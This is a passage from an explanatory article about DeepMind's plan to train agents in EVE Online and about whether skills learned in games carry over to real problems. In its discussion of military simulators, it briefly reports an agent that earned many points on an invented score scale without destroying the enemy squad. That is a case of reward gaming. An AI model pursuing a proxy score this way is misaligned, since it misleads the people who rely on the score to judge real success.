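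The methods that worked for AlphaStar would struggle with such long plans. AlphaStar acted about every 370 milliseconds, and at that rate an agent would make around 7 million decisions in a month. The discount factor would have to be about 0.9999999 per step for a reward at the end of the month to keep half its weight at the beginning. The agent would also get little practice, because the 200 years of play behind some versions of AlphaStar would be enough for about 10 million ten-minute matches but only 200 attempts at a plan that takes a year. An agent for EVE Online will probably have to work with larger steps than single commands and learn much more from each attempt.

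The research starts on an offline copy of EVE Online. It will then move to EVE Frontier, a related game in which players can program parts of the world, so the rules may change. DeepMind says it would consider bringing agents into the live EVE Online only once their abilities are mature. Starting offline protects the players, but the first stage cannot fully test the fourth ability, because the live game's politics and markets depend on thousands of people.

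The only result so far is a help system that uses Google's Gemini model to answer beginners' questions, based on experienced players' answers. It is useful to new players but does not play the game, and DeepMind had apparently published no results from an agent that does by early December 2026. DeepMind is also cautious about whether the work will be useful outside games. Moufarek and Bolton write that the tasks its agents learn across its growing collection of games "may one day transfer" to real problems.

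### Scores, rules and cheap failure

Sceptics doubt that games can prepare an agent for real-world problems, because a game provides a score, fixed rules and unlimited chances to fail with little consequence, and the world usually does not. DeepMind's own researchers accept much of this. Silver told the BBC in 2020 that the real world is messy and "no-one gives us a rulebook for how it works" (BBC's *DeepMind's AI agent MuZero could turbocharge YouTube*). Moufarek and Bolton make the same point about scores.

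The military projects show how hard it is to replace a game's built-in score. StarCraft's rules determine who has won, but Corbett had to invent a scale of points for destroying an enemy squad, and the agent earned many points without destroying it. For the crises in *MA-Bench*, expert planners had to write more than a thousand criteria, and even those cover only a written analysis, not its consequences. The chance to fail repeatedly without real harm is just as hard to replace. The strongest learning program on the TigerClaw map fought 112,000 battles in training, and no army could practise that way with soldiers. Chollet's objection that unlimited practice can produce skill at a game applies most strongly here, because that practice is not available outside the game.

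The usual reply is that agents whose mistakes could be serious can only be studied safely in simulators. A squad leader who tests a plan in Corbett's simulator risks nobody's life. Hilmar Pétursson, who runs Fenris Creations, hopes that EVE Online will show how people and AI can live together "before we have to contend with the same questions in real life". Hassabis told Fast Company Middle East (2026) that games capture something important about life and let people practise it many times.

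This is a good reason to begin in a simulator, but whether the results hold outside one depends on how much the simulator leaves out. MuZero trained on the actual video encoder, so what it learned applied directly to YouTube. AlphaProof's proofs are valid wherever they come from, because the checker applies the same logic everywhere. In Corbett's simulator, soldiers cannot enter buildings, take cover in them or call for artillery, so a plan that works there might fail in a real village.

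EVE Online is a game, but real people pursuing their own aims create its alliances, markets and frauds. Moving agents from the offline copy to EVE Frontier could therefore provide an early test of transfer, by showing whether agents that learned without human players can cope when people bargain with them and deceive them.
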